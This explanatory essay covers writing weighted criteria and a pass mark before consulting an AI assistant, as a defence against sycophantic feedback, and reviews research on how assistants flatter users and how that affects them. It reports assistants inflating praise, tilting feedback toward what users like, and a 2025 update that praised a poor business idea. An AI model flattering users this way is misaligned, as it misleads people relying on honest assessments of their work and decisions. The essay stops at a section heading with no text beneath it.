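# Writing your own criteria first as a defence against sycophantic AI feedback

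## What sycophantic feedback is, and the idea of writing your standards first

AI assistants such as ChatGPT often judge a user's work more kindly than it deserves. For example, a founder might ask an assistant whether her business plan is ready to show to investors. If she believes an overly kind answer, she may put her savings into a plan that a stranger would have told her to revise.

One proposed defence is to write the standard down first. Before opening the conversation, the founder notes what the plan has to achieve, how much each requirement counts and how good the plan must be overall. She can then compare the assistant's reply with a standard she set before hearing any praise.

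### What counts as sycophancy

In everyday English, a sycophant flatters powerful people to gain something. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) gathered entries from five online dictionaries, and insincerity and self-interest recur in them. AI researchers have mostly dropped the self-interest, because a model's output does not reveal an intention. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) follows the convention of treating sycophancy as a pattern in what models write, and finds no consistent definition of it across the field. A workable definition is an assistant's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user more than the facts or the work warrant.

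The key words in that definition are "beyond what the facts or the work warrant". *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) likewise says that politeness, warmth, appropriate empathy and genuine agreement are not sycophantic on their own. It faults affirmation that displaces independent judgement, and holds that a reply can be sycophantic without containing a factual error. Suppose the founder mentions that she has already resigned from her job, and the assistant then calls her plan ready. If it would have warned a neutral enquirer about weak demand, the reply is sycophantic even if every sentence in it is defensible.

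Praise also differs from agreement, since an assistant can contradict a user and flatter her in the same paragraph. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) defines excess praise as the praise in a reply minus the praise the situation warrants, with any negative result set to zero. The warranted amount depends on the quality of the contribution and on what could be expected of the person, so a compliment that suits a child who has added five and five would be absurd for a mathematics professor. The founder may well deserve warm encouragement for her effort as a first-time planner, but that encouragement has no bearing on whether an investor should give her money.

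Some sycophancy contains no compliment. Ye and colleagues sort sycophantic behaviours by whether they concern the user's position or the user as a person, and by whether they are explicit or implicit. Open praise of someone's work is explicit. The implicit forms include lowering standards to fit an assumption about the user's ability. Of the 70 papers they reviewed, 44 covered models that give up a correct answer in favour of a user's error, and only one covered this lowering of standards. A founder can discount a compliment, but she is much less likely to notice that the assistant has judged her plan by the standards of a student project.

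A well-known case of the loud kind involved a business idea. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and three days later began to withdraw it. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the update made the model "noticeably more sycophantic". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* lists praise for a plan to sell excrement on a stick among the exchanges that users reported. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong*, a user said on Reddit that ChatGPT had called the idea genius and suggested putting $30,000 into it.

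That answer would fool few people. Sycophancy is harder to spot when a plan has real strengths and one serious weakness, because an assistant can reach a favourable verdict by dwelling on things that are true. In guidelines quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode*, OpenAI asks for "a firm sounding board". Anthropic, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison reproduces on his weblog, lists "praise proportional to the merit of ideas" among the signs that a model is not being sycophantic. Judging whether praise is proportional requires some measure of merit, and a founder who has not written one down will tend to take it from the assistant's reply.

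### The verdict as a weighted sum

A criterion is one stated standard by which to judge a piece of work, a plan or a claim. A weight is the share of the overall verdict that one criterion carries, and the weights add up to 1. If each criterion also receives a score, the verdict V is the sum of weight times score:

V = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for the British civil service, gives this as the standard form for comparing options that serve several objectives at once. Deciding whether something is ready also requires a pass mark, T, which is the lowest overall score at which the user will accept the work or go ahead with the plan. The plan passes if V ≥ T. Examination boards set pass marks too. Cizek's *An NCME Instructional Module on Setting Passing Scores* (1996) describes the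 passing score as the lowest score at which an examinee counts as competent, or receives the licence or the place.

Suppose the founder wants to sell a subscription for sharpening kitchen knives. She chooses three criteria: demand (will enough people pay?), clarity (can a reader follow how the business makes money?) and novelty (does anyone else offer it?). She gives them weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 and sets the pass mark at 7 out of 10. The plan reads well and has no obvious rival, but the people she interviewed were lukewarm. A fair judge would score it 3 for demand, 8 for clarity and 8 for novelty. Then

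V = 0.5 × 3 + 0.2 × 8 + 0.3 × 8 = 1.5 + 1.6 + 2.4 = 5.5

and the plan fails. There are three ways to turn that result into a pass without changing anything in the plan or learning anything new about the customers.

| What moves | Weights (demand, clarity, novelty) | Scores (same order) | V | T | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 3, 8, 8 | 5.5 | 7 | Fails |
| The weights | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 3, 8, 8 | 7.0 | 7 | Passes |
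| The demand score | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 6, 8, 8 | 7.0 | 7 | Passes |
| The pass mark | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 3, 8, 8 | 5.5 | 5.5 | Passes |

In a conversation, none of these changes would look like arithmetic. The assistant shifts the weights when it says that originality sets great companies apart and that customers tend to follow, and the founder comes away believing that novelty mattered most all along. It raises the demand score when it describes lukewarm interviews as "promising early interest". It lowers the pass mark when it says that no plan is ever perfect and that this one is good enough to start with. A sensible adviser might say any of these things on another occasion, so a founder may find it hard to object. The common result is called agreeable drift, in which a verdict moves toward what the user hoped to hear without new evidence to justify it.

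The changes also add up. Suppose the weight on demand drops from 0.5 to 0.4, with the difference going to the other two criteria, while the demand score rises from 3 to 4.5 and the pass mark falls from 7 to 6.5. The plan now scores 0.4 × 4.5 + 0.6 × 8 = 6.6 and passes, though no single change would have been enough.

### What a written standard can hold in place

The founder can write down the weights and the pass mark before she consults anyone. The British guide notes that organisations sometimes do this before they know what the options are, as when they design a scheme for evaluating tenders. If the assistant's reply later makes novelty seem more important than demand, her note will still have 0.5 beside demand. She can cross the figure out, but she will know that she has changed her standard, and she can ask herself what she learned that justified the change.

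The main limit of this defence is that criteria written in advance can set the weights and the pass mark but not, by themselves, the scores, because scoring depends on examining the plan. If she asks the assistant for the scores, it can still flatter her by inflating them, and the resulting verdict may look more trustworthy than a plain compliment because it comes with a calculation.

Fixed weights at least let her see where inflated scores would matter. With her weights, each extra point for demand adds 0.5 to the total, while a point for clarity adds only 0.2. If the assistant gave full marks for clarity and novelty but left demand at 3, the total would be 1.5 + 2 + 3 = 6.5, still short of 7. The plan could then pass only if the demand score also rose, though one more point would be enough. She should therefore ask the assistant for the reasons behind its demand score.

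A rubric, which is a written set of criteria with a description of the work that gets each score, makes those grounds easier to inspect. The descriptions need to be specific, because a scale from "poor" to "excellent" leaves the judge to decide what the words mean. The founder might write that a plan gets 3 for demand if people liked the idea in interviews but nobody has paid, and 6 if thirty strangers have left a deposit. To raise the score from 3 to 6, a judge would have to claim that the deposits exist, which she can check against her bank account. The Government Analysis Function warns that when people rate options directly without a defined scale, their ratings mix how well an option performs with how much they like that performance. A rubric leaves less room for this, but it cannot remove judgement from criteria such as clarity, which can't be checked against a record.

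She could also set a minimum score for a single criterion. The formula is compensatory, meaning that a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. The Academy of Medical Royal Colleges' *Guidance for standard setting* (2015), which covers examinations for doctors, contrasts this with conjunctive standards, under which a candidate must also pass certain parts separately. If demand must score at least 5, the knife-sharpening plan fails whatever the weights are. The guidance reports that examiners tend to like such rules, while assessment specialists tend to prefer the plain total because the score on any single part contains a good deal of measurement error. For someone consulting an assistant, a minimum prevents reweighting from rescuing the plan, but it also makes the result depend more on the demand score, which flattery can inflate.

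The founder needs to choose her weights carefully, or she will lock in a mistake. It is better to weight each criterion by how much it would matter to go from its worst realistic level to its best, a method known as swing weighting. According to the British guide, inexperienced practitioners often ask instead which criterion sounds most important. If every version of her plan would be about equally clear, clarity should get little weight, however much she values good writing. The guide also treats the answer "it depends" as a warning. Novelty may be worth a great deal to her if people want the service and almost nothing if they don't, and a simple weighted sum cannot express that. Requiring a minimum level of demand is a rough fix.

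The pass mark is harder to justify, and the founder can't claim much authority for the number 7. Cizek recounts a dispute among measurement specialists in the 1970s, in which one critic, Glass, called attempts to set such standards arbitrary, and many in the field later gave up the idea that there is a correct cut-off to discover. Cizek also cites Michael Kane's distinction between the performance standard, which is the minimally adequate level for some purpose, and the passing score, which expresses that level as a number. The founder should therefore write the purpose beside the number, for example "7: ready to ask strangers for money". If she later decides only to show the plan to a friend with business experience, a lower mark may be reasonable because the purpose has changed. If she still plans to ask strangers for money, she needs another reason to lower the mark.

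None of this makes the founder's first standard a good one. According to the British guide, its method indicates what people should decide if they are consistent with preferences they stated earlier, and earlier preferences can be foolish. She may also have shaped hers to suit the plan. She wrote the plan before the criteria, knows that novelty is its strong point, and can give novelty a weight of 0.5 without any help from an assistant. Writing the criteria before the conversation protects only against what happens in the conversation. To guard against her own fondness for the plan, she would have to write them before the plan.

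Writing your standards first is a form of precommitment, which means making a choice now that restricts or guides your later choices. The classic example is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them. Employers precommit when they settle their hiring criteria before meeting the candidates, and scientists do so when they preregister a study, recording their planned analysis before they see the data. Most of the evidence for using precommitment against sycophantic feedback is indirect. It comes from hiring and science, or from research on separate parts of the defence, and no published trial appears to have tested the whole defence on people consulting an AI assistant.

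## How assistants bend their feedback and what that does to users

Setting standards in advance is worth the founder's trouble only if assistants bend their feedback and this changes what people think or do. The evidence that assistants do this is strong, but the evidence about its effect on people is more mixed. In the largest experiment described here, talking to a measurably sycophantic assistant moved people away from their first inclination, the opposite of what most experts had predicted.

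### Why training can reward agreement

Companies build an assistant from a base model, which has learned to predict the next word in a large body of text. They train it on examples of good replies, a stage called supervised fine-tuning, and then on people's preferences. The best-known method for this last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which crowd workers see two replies to the same request and pick the better one. A preference model learns to predict their picks, and the company adjusts the assistant until its replies score well. If the workers tend to pick replies that agree with the person asking, the preference model will learn to score agreement highly and the assistant will learn to agree, even if no one intended this.

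Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for that leaning in 15,000 pairs of replies from preference data published by the AI company Anthropic. They had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful and which sat closer to the user's beliefs, and then fitted a model of the workers' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + αₙφₙ)

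Each φ is +1 if reply A has more of a feature, −1 if reply B does and 0 if they are equal. The function σ turns the sum into a probability. The sum has the same form as the founder's verdict, but the researchers inferred the weights, α, from the workers' choices. No single feature moved the probability by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though the feature that ranked first depended on how the researchers set up the analysis. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen. The workers apparently wanted both truth and agreement, and when the two conflicted, people and preference models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic reply over a correct one.

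In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model more sycophantic. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the company blamed a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened another signal that kept sycophancy in check.

Preference training may nonetheless get too much of the blame. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three small open models, using the copies their developers publish from each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning but before any preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. On the test of whether a model repeats an opinion the user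 has just expressed, OLMo 3 scored 71.6% as a base model, 79.6% after fine-tuning, 81.8% after preference training and 93.5% in its final release, which followed a further round of reinforcement learning.

These models have between three and eight billion parameters, and the result may not carry over to the much larger assistants most people use. It also doesn't contradict OpenAI's account of one update. But if the result does carry over, better ratings from users would remove only part of the problem, because much of the agreeableness comes from the training text and example replies that developers select.

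### Same text, different feedback

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether feedback depends on anything besides the work. They asked five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to comment on maths solutions, arguments and poems. They then repeated each request with an added sentence in which the user claimed to really like the text, to really dislike it, to have written it or not to have written it. GPT-4 judged whether the new comments were more positive than the original ones. A fair reviewer's comments shouldn't have changed much, since the text was the same. The assistants' comments were more positive when the user claimed to like the text or to have written it, and less positive when the user claimed to dislike it.

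Those models are long out of date. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) repeated the test on GPT-5.4-mini, once with its default behaviour and once with an instruction to put accuracy ahead of agreement. The table gives the percentage of comparisons, excluding ties, in which the feedback was more positive with the added sentence than without it. A figure of 50 would mean the sentence made no difference on balance.

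| The user's added claim | Ordinary assistant | Assistant told to put accuracy first |
|---|---|---|
| Really likes the text | 94.7 | 65.2 |
| Wrote the text | 79.5 | 64.4 |
| Did not write the text | 45.6 | 48.0 |
| Really dislikes the text | 2.2 | 7.1 |

Users' enthusiasm for a text biased the feedback more than their authorship of it did. The instruction removed about two thirds of the bias toward texts the user liked, but it did little about the bias against texts the user disliked. A founder who starts by saying she no longer likes her plan may therefore get unfairly harsh feedback on it. These figures measure how often the feedback became more positive but not by how much, so a single kinder adjective could count as a change.

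Assistants also give excess praise. Vennemeyer and colleagues found it in 12.0% of replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15.1% from GPT-5.4, 29.0% from Qwen3 30B and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash. The rates varied sharply by subject. Claude overpraised 1.3% of contributions on economics questions with a known answer and 41.9% of contributions on moral dilemmas. A business plan has no known answer, so it is probably closer to the moral dilemmas. Adding "What do you think?" after the user's contribution raised the rate in all four models, including from 7.1% to 15.2% in GPT-5.4.

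The same researchers sorted the exchanges into ten groups by how much praise each one warranted. For GPT-5.4, the warranted amount rose from 0.04 in the lowest group to 8.12 in the highest, while the praise it gave rose only from 0.43 to 1.87. It gave the weakest contributions about ten times the praise they warranted and the best ones less than a quarter. So a founder who hears that her plan is insightful learns very little about which group it belongs to. How much praise a contribution warrants is a matter of judgement, and two experienced schoolteachers who labelled replies independently agreed with the researchers only moderately (an average kappa of 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

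For *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including leading consumer models as of September 2026. Each message described a decision and mentioned which way the user was leaning. Every model gave, on average, more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The researchers found no significant trend in this bias since 2024.

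### What the flattery did to people

The most widely discussed experiments concern personal disputes. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed what a user had done 49% more often than human respondents did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. They chose only posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

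The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an assistant over eight turns. Those who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, 25% higher than the other group, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where ratings of being in the right were up to 62% higher and willingness to repair the relationship was up to 28% lower. In what participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received the critical version apologised or admitted fault, against 50% of those who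 had received the flattering one.

These are sizeable effects for one short exchange, but the experiments don't show how much of the difference came from flattery making people surer of themselves and how much from criticism making them less sure. Every participant received either approval or disapproval. The researchers left out neutral replies after finding that people often took them as approval, and they didn't include a group that received no advice.

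Bo and colleagues studied technical problems, where a mistake shows up in the result. They gave 24 undergraduates who were new to machine learning two faulty programs to repair, each with four planted errors. Every student used two chatbots, one per program, both built on the same model. One went along with the student's misconceptions and the other corrected them. On average, students achieved 49.3% of the possible improvement with the correcting chatbot and 4.8% with the agreeable one, which was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement.

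The students asked both chatbots a similar number of questions based on misconceptions and relied on both about equally often, so the difference lay mostly in the chatbots' answers. One student asked the agreeable chatbot a mistaken question, got an encouraging answer with irrelevant code and spent several turns trying to make the code run. The study is small, and individual results varied widely. The researchers also acknowledge that their set-up probably exaggerated the contrast, because a separate model with access to the solutions first identified each student's mistakes and passed them on to the chatbot.

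The results are different for feedback on a person's own writing, which is closer to the founder's situation. Naveed and Fain had 198 people write two emails, one complaining to a shop about the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about a noisy neighbour. Each participant wrote a draft alone, got comments at least twice from one of four versions of an assistant, and then submitted a final draft. The versions were an ordinary assistant, one told to put accuracy first, a mildly sycophantic one and a strongly sycophantic one. All four could comment on the email but were told not to rewrite it. A language model graded the drafts from 0 to 5 using the marking scheme of an English-language exam, without being told which version each participant had used.

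Drafts improved by about 0.3 points on average. The gain was largest with the accuracy-first version (0.34) and smallest with the strongly sycophantic one (0.24), but once the researchers allowed for the quality of the first drafts, the final scores did not differ detectably. The researchers raise the possibility that a complaint about headphones is too easy to write for bad advice to do much damage. A first-time founder may well depend on an assistant to find the faults in her plan, whereas someone who can already write a decent email doesn't need that help with it.

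In a separate study, Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with the same four versions. The accuracy-first version was by far the most reliable when a simulated user repeatedly pushed wrong answers. It ended with 81.9% of its answers correct, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary assistant and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic version. But participants liked it least. On five-point scales, they rated it 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version, and they trusted it less than the ordinary assistant. The instructions changed tone as well as agreement, so participants may have been reacting to its tone. Either way, a company that relies on user ratings would have little reason to choose the accuracy-first version.

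### An experiment that points the other way

Conlon and Schwardmann tested how consulting an ordinary assistant compares with consulting nobody, a question the other experiments leave open. In March 2026 they recruited 1,510 American adults and drew on 30 decision problems that economists and psychologists commonly study, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger, how to split money between a savings account and an investment fund, or what tax a fictional person owes. Each participant worked through ten problems. After reading each one, they clicked which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or first chatted with an assistant for about three minutes. The chat's default opening message included the participant's leaning.

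The assistant was plainly sycophantic. It gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and it flattered users on average in all 30 problems. If people took this at face value, those leaning toward a high number should have gone higher and those leaning toward a low number should have gone lower. To test this, the researchers fitted the equation

choice = α + β₀·Up + β₁·T·Up + β₂·T·Down + error

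where Up and Down mark a participant's initial leaning and T is 1 if the participant talked to the assistant. The change in the gap between the two groups is β₁ − β₂, and a positive value means that the conversation drove them apart. The estimates were −0.113 and 0.103, in standard deviations of the choices people made without an assistant. The gap therefore shrank by 0.22 standard deviations. Without any conversation it stood at about 1.03, so three minutes with a flattering assistant closed roughly a fifth of it.

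The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 problems, and the results did not differ between moral and financial problems. Of 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that the conversations would widen the gap.

A second version of the assistant was also told to help participants feel confident in the way they were leaning. The share of its arguments that favoured the user's side rose from 62% to 77%, and the narrowing almost disappeared, falling to 0.03 standard deviations. The two groups still ended up no further apart than if they had talked to no one. Participants rated this version slightly less useful than the ordinary one and were slightly less inclined to use it again.

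This result fits the experiments on quarrels better than it first seems to. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering assistant with a critical one and found that flattery left people surer of themselves. Conlon and Schwardmann compared more flattery with less and similarly found that more flattery kept people closer to their original positions. They also included a comparison with no assistant, in which ordinary sycophantic advice looks better than no advice.

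It is harder to say whether this improved the choices. On problems with a correct answer, people who had talked to the ordinary assistant came 0.12 standard deviations closer to that answer. But most of the problems have no correct answer, and two people who move toward each other may both be moving toward whatever the assistant tends to recommend. Participants also became more confident in their decisions, including those where nobody could check whether the confidence was justified.

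Unlike the founder, none of these participants had written what was being discussed or given up a job for it. They clicked to show which way they leaned on a problem they had first seen a minute earlier. These differences matter because flattery may have a stronger effect when people's identities are at stake, as Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge.

### Can people allow for flattery?

Conlon and Schwardmann think their participants expected the assistant to flatter them and corrected for it. As a simplified example, suppose two people are estimating something on a scale from 0 to 10. One starts at 8 and the other at 4. The assistant's honest estimate is 6, but it shifts its answer one point toward whoever is asking, so the first person hears 7 and the second hears 5. If both know about the shift, they undo it and recover the 6. If each then settles halfway between 6 and their own starting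 point, the gap between them shrinks from 4 to 2, and they end at 7 and 5, just as they would have without the flattery.

More generally, let D be the starting gap, k the weight that each person gives to the advice, b the actual shading and e the shading they expect. Then

gap afterwards = (1 − k)·D + 2k·(b − e)

Only the unexpected part of the flattery, b − e, does harm. With D = 4 and k = 0.5, if two people expect no flattery and each gets one point of it, the gap between them shrinks only to 3. If the assistant flatters each of them by two points more than they expect, the gap stays at 4 and the conversation seems to have had no effect, which is roughly what happened with the more sycophantic version. They end up further apart than they started only if the unexpected flattery exceeds half the starting gap.

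Some of the findings fit this account. Participants who used AI at least weekly, and so had more chance to learn what it is like, converged more than the others. Participants also converged more when the assistant gave more facts and a larger share of opposing arguments, which suggests that they were taking in information. Convergence was unrelated to how long they chatted, so extra time to think is a less likely explanation. Conlon and Schwardmann describe these analyses as exploratory, and the pattern among frequent users could have other causes, since people who use AI every week differ from other people in many ways.

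Discounting also works badly if the assistant says much the same about good and bad work, which is close to what Vennemeyer and colleagues found for praise. Subtracting a point works when the assistant adds about a point to everything. A founder who knows that her assistant calls most plans insightful won't be fooled when it says this about hers, but she won't learn from the praise whether her plan is any good.

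Chandra and colleagues (2026), whom Conlon and Schwardmann cite, are more pessimistic. Their title asserts that sycophantic chatbots cause "delusional spiraling, even in ideal Bayesians". An ideal Bayesian is an imaginary reasoner who revises every belief exactly as probability theory requires. A small example shows one way flattery could mislead such a reasoner. Suppose the founder thinks the market for her service is equally likely to be good or bad. In a good market, seven of ten similar businesses would have survived, and in a bad one, three of ten. The assistant names three that survived.

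If the assistant had picked three of the ten at random, the chance of getting three survivors would be (7 × 6 × 5)/(10 × 9 × 8), or 210/720, in a good market and 6/720 in a bad one. Three survivors would then be 35 times as likely in a good market, which should raise her confidence in the market from 50% to 97%. But if the assistant was looking for encouraging examples, it could have found three survivors in either market, and her confidence should stay at 50%. Every fact it gave her is true, but she can apply the rules of probability correctly and still be badly wrong because she has misjudged how the assistant chose its facts. The two camps therefore disagree largely about how well real users judge this, and Conlon and Schwardmann's participants seem to have judged it fairly well for short conversations with a typical assistant.

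Assistants can also mislead people who use them to test a hunch. In a puzzle the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960, participants learn that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obey a hidden rule and propose other triples to work out what it is. Many suspect that the numbers must be even and rise by two. They try 8, 10, 12, hear that it fits and grow more certain, although the rule is only that the numbers increase. To discover this, they would have to try a triple that doesn't fit their guess, such as 1, 2, 3. An assistant that supplies examples in line with the user's guess would keep her repeating the same kind of test. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, Batista and Griffiths (2026) found evidence that using AI may strengthen people's confirmation bias in this puzzle.

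### How often people notice

Most of the students in Bo and colleagues' experiment did not spot the flattery, even though they had used an agreeable chatbot and a correcting one in the same session. Afterwards, 12 of the 24 reported no difference between the two. Another five noticed a difference but attributed it to things like formatting or depth of explanation, and only seven described anything like agreeableness. Some students blamed themselves. One thought they had done worse with the agreeable chatbot because they had asked it uninformed questions. The students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful and reliable, but said the correcting one offered more alternative ideas.

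Cheng and colleagues found that people often described the sycophantic assistant as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In one experiment, they told some participants that a reply came from an AI system and others that a person had written it. Those told it came from AI trusted the source less and rated the reply lower, but the flattery changed their judgements just as much. People can evidently be wary of AI in general without recognising how far a particular reply is biased in their favour.

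Some users notice when an assistant is being sycophantic. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) uses 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments, written in the second half of 2025 on a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT, to study how people recognised sycophancy. Some compared ChatGPT's reply with another assistant's. Others noticed that ChatGPT reversed itself when they reworded a question. One person building a startup deliberately gave it weak business ideas and found that it supported them all. The researchers searched for discussions of flattery, so their data can show how people detect it but not how many fail to.

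The startup user's method depends on already knowing that an idea is weak. A student in Bo and colleagues' study made the same point, saying that wrong answers are easy to spot in a field you know well, but that this wasn't one. The people who most need honest feedback seem to have the hardest time detecting sycophancy. Experience with chatbots may help a little. The agreeable chatbot reduced the accuracy of students' beliefs less among frequent chatbot users than among infrequent users. This agrees with what Conlon and Schwardmann saw, though a difference between subgroups of 24 people is weak evidence.

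### Scores, weights or the pass mark?

A written standard can keep the founder's weights and pass mark from changing, but not the scores, so it would help to know whether flattery changes the weights, the pass mark or the scores. None of the user experiments tracked participants' criteria. The researchers recorded people's conclusions, which can shift when any of the three changes.

Bo and colleagues came closest to measuring scores. Before and after each session, their students judged statements about what was wrong with the program and gave their confidence in each judgement. The correcting chatbot moved their confidence toward the truth, but the agreeable one did not. The students' judgements were beliefs about facts, like the founder's belief about how many people would pay for sharpened knives, and giving demand a weight of 0.5 would not have corrected such beliefs.

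The results on quarrels could reflect a change in how much weight users give to different considerations. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were much less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Someone who judges her own conduct after reading such a reply may give that point of view no weight, though she normally would. She may equally apply her usual standards and decide that she met them. The participants' ratings of how right they were can't distinguish between these explanations.

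Conlon and Schwardmann's data have the same ambiguity. The share of arguments on the user's side predicted people's choices better than the assistant's agreement or flattery did. In one problem, participants decide how many dull counting tasks to do for pay. An assistant that mentions the high hourly wage and leaves out the boredom may be informing the user about the wage or nudging her to care more about it. The researchers listed 201 such considerations and recorded which ones the assistant raised, but that record doesn't show how much each consideration mattered to the participant before and after the conversation.

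There is almost no evidence about the pass mark. Naveed and Fain graded the emails against an examination board's scale, so participants' own ideas of "good enough" didn't affect the score. The closest evidence comes from the revisions, in which participants using the accuracy-first assistant lengthened their emails by 14.7 words on average, compared with 6.7 for those using the mildly sycophantic one. The second group may have settled for a lower standard, or may just have received fewer suggestions to act on.

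Like the founder, the students in Bo and colleagues' study wrote something down before opening the chatbot. They wrote initial hypotheses about what was wrong with the program, and the researchers encouraged them to begin the conversation from those, because in pilot sessions students who asked openly what was wrong gave the agreeable chatbot no belief to agree with, and the two chatbots then behaved alike. Writing first did not protect the students, since they wrote guesses at the answer and passed them on. Criteria reveal less. If the founder writes that demand counts for half of the verdict, that doesn't show how well she thinks her plan scores on it. But if she tells the assistant that novelty counts for half, it may well infer what she is proud of.

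## Does fixing criteria in advance stop people from bending them?

The experiments on flattery recorded people's conclusions but did not establish whether their standards had changed. Psychologists have studied directly whether people change their standards, though when judging job applicants, research findings and consumer goods rather than AI feedback. In those settings, people sometimes reach the verdict they favour by changing how much weight they give each criterion, and some evidence suggests that stating the criteria first prevents this. People also reach that verdict by scoring the evidence generously, which fixing the weights in advance can't prevent.

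### How people arrive at the verdict they favour

People tend to define success in terms of what they already have. Ziva Kunda's *Motivated Inference* (1987) found that people form theories in which their own attributes lead to good outcomes, such as a happy marriage or professional success. Vague standards make this easier. *Ambiguity and Self-Evaluation* (1989), by David Dunning, Judith Meyerowitz and Amy Holzberg, found that people rated themselves most flatteringly on traits that can describe many kinds of behaviour. Someone who arrives late every day can probably find a sense in which she is sensible, but she can't easily call herself punctual. "Ready for investors" is closer to "sensible" than to "punctual", so a founder can sincerely believe her plan meets that standard.

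People can also bend criteria to favour someone else. In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked participants to assess an applicant for police chief. Some read about a man and others about a woman, and the applicant was either streetwise with little formal education or well educated with little street experience. Participants credited the man and the woman with the same strengths and weaknesses. But they tended to treat whichever credentials the man had as the ones a police chief needs, and they did not do this for the woman. In a second experiment, on hiring a professor of women's studies, participants favoured women.

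In terms of the founder's weighted sum, the evaluators changed the weights but not the scores. This bias is hard to catch because everything an evaluator believes about the candidate may be accurate.

Scores can also move even when people start with no favourite. In an experiment reported in *Information distortion in the evaluation of a single option* (Bond, Carlson and colleagues, 2007), 118 undergraduates imagined that an aunt had given them $150 toward a handheld electronic organiser. They read six pages about one model. Some students read a favourable page about its functions first and an unfavourable page about its price, roughly $200, fifth. The others read the price page first and the functions page fifth. Earlier tests had shown that the other four pages were neutral on average.

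After each page, the students rated how appealing that information alone made the organiser, on a scale from 1 to 9. The neutral pages averaged 6.06 among students who had started with the good news and 4.86 among those who had started with the bad. Even the price scored higher when it came fifth, after the good news (5.02), than when it came first (4.06). Both groups read the same six pages, but 48% of those who began with the good news chose to buy the organiser, compared with 22% of those who began with the bad.

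Bond and colleagues explain this as a pull toward coherence, in which people form a leaning from early information and then interpret later information to fit it. Their second experiment asked 54 students to assess four scholarship applicants under six headings, such as exam results, work experience and letters of recommendation. Some students decided whether to award a scholarship, while others rated each applicant's merit. Those deciding on awards rated the later headings 6.42 on average when they leaned toward an award after the first heading, and 5.10 when they leaned against. Among those rating merit, the corresponding averages were 6.61 and 4.77.

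These gaps probably overstate the distortion. The researchers let the students' leanings form on their own, so a student who scores everything generously would appear both to lean toward an award and to rate later headings highly. The first experiment avoids this problem because the researchers controlled which page came first. Still, every student in the second experiment worked from the same fixed list of headings, and the list alone evidently did not keep each student's scores independent across headings. The researchers found a similar bias in a third experiment, where people valued a lottery, even though the only information was a prize and a chance of winning. Numbers leave less room for interpretation than prose, but people still have to decide whether a number is good.

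Fixed weights offer no protection against a general lift of this kind. If a good first impression raises every score by d points, the new verdict is

w₁(s₁ + d) + w₂(s₂ + d) + … + wₙ(sₙ + d) = V + d

because the weights add up to 1. The founder's plan scored 5.5 with fair scores. If each score rose by 1.2, which was the gap between the two groups of students on the neutral pages, the plan would reach 6.7 whatever weights she had chosen. The scales differ slightly and the comparison is only a rough one, but it would leave her within a third of a point of her pass mark. An assistant that opens its reply with a compliment might create a leaning in the same way, though the students in these experiments were responding to information and not to praise.

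Simon, Pham and colleagues (2004) had college students rate their agreement with a series of separate arguments, then gave them a complex legal case in which those arguments conflicted. When the students rated the arguments again, their ratings had shifted to form a more coherent picture, even when the researchers had told them to delay their decision. Nobody had asked the students to treat their first ratings as binding, so the experiment doesn't show that a deliberate commitment would fail. But it does suggest that stating a view beforehand is a weak safeguard if people later form the view afresh.

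### Stating the criteria before seeing the applicant

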